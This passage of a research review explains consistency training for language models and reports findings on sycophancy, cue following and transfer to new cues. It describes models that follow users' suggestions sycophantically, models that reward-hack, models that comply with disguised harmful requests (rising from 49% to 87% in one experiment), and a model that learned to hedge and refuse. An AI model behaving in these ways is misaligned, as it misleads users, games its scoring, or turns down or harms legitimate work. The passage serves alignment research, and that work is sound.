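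Both methods assume that the model answers the plain prompt well. Irpan and colleagues ensured this for harmful requests by keeping only those that the model refused when undisguised. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* shows what can happen when the assumption fails, using models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. In models that were already sycophantic, BCT raised the rate of sycophancy by 10 percentage points on average (not statistically significant) and ACT by 19. However, BCT cut *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 49 points, and ACT cut it by 55.

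A consistent model can also be useless, like the constant representation, which is the same for every photograph. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for using the same tone on paired political prompts led it to hedge and refuse. Rewarding only equal helpfulness led it to endorse any stance the prompt requested, so the paper's method combines the two rewards.

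### When the cue is right

A user's opinion is sometimes correct. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods, including BCT and ACT, on the same 1,213 questions. They tested each model on questions it had answered wrongly without a cue. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones; the difference was between −2 and +7 percentage points.

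An invariant model cannot benefit from a correct cue, because its answer does not depend on the cue. In the training data, the suggestion was right for only 20% of the questions, about what random guessing among four or five options would give, so the model lost little by ignoring it. Users who know their subject are right far more often. Their opinions are evidence and so count as content, which a model should not be invariant to. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT whose target answers took the cue's correctness into account, but neither taught the models to tell right cues from wrong ones.

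Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, come closer to the coin toss that set the landscape in the cows and camels example. They tell the model that most people chose a certain answer, and make that answer right in half of the training questions. With two options, as in their tests, this cue carries no information about which answer is right. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and penalises wrong answers that follow the cue. Unlike BCT, this requires labels. The design is that of a randomised experiment on the cue, though they present no causal graph.

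| Qwen3-4B, accuracy on new subjects | No cue | Right cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| After training | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |

Wrong cues now lower the model's score by only about one point, while right cues still raise it by more than seven. The model is therefore not strictly invariant to the cue, although Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the best policy under their reward ignores it entirely. When they trained only on wrong cues, the model learned to avoid the cued answer, and the share of answers that stayed the same after they added a right cue fell from 90% to 71%.

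### Cues that were not in training

Chua and colleagues trained a model with suggested answers as the only cue and tested it on eight other cues. The table covers five of these. It shows the increase in biased answers that each cue caused, except for "Are you sure?" and the order of two texts, where it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training | Fine-tuning without cues | BCT |
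|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The order of two texts to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The invariance carried over to most of the cues, but hardly at all to the order of the texts. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the order adds no text for the model to ignore. The average reduction on new cues was 37% when training used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, and 20% when it used a single wording.

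Wang, Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit. After training on claims about what most people chose, their model's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.6% when an authority backed a wrong answer, but fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the right answer came second in the list. Their largest gain on a new cue, from 45.9% to 85.0% with distracting information, is doubtful because the four scores before training are almost identical for two different sets of questions, which suggests a copying error.

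The training can fail even when a familiar cue merely moves to another part of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues always put the suggestion before the question in training. In Llama, ACT then removed 82% of the harmful influence of cues placed before the answer options, but only 17% for equally strong cues placed after them. Training with cues in several positions made BCT work better on cues at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved BCT's effect on cues at the start. BCT hardly helped Llama with other kinds of cues. After training, the network could still follow cues through a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to their state without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors.

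Gautam and colleagues tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one kind of failure affects other kinds. BCT on disguised harmful requests reduced the influence of users' suggestions by 58%, even though it did not reduce compliance with harmful requests in their test (49% before, 51% after). In another experiment, they used BCT to keep the model calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The model became calmer, but its compliance with disguised harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. They think the model learned to stay engaged under pressure, which helps with an impatient user but is dangerous when the model should refuse.
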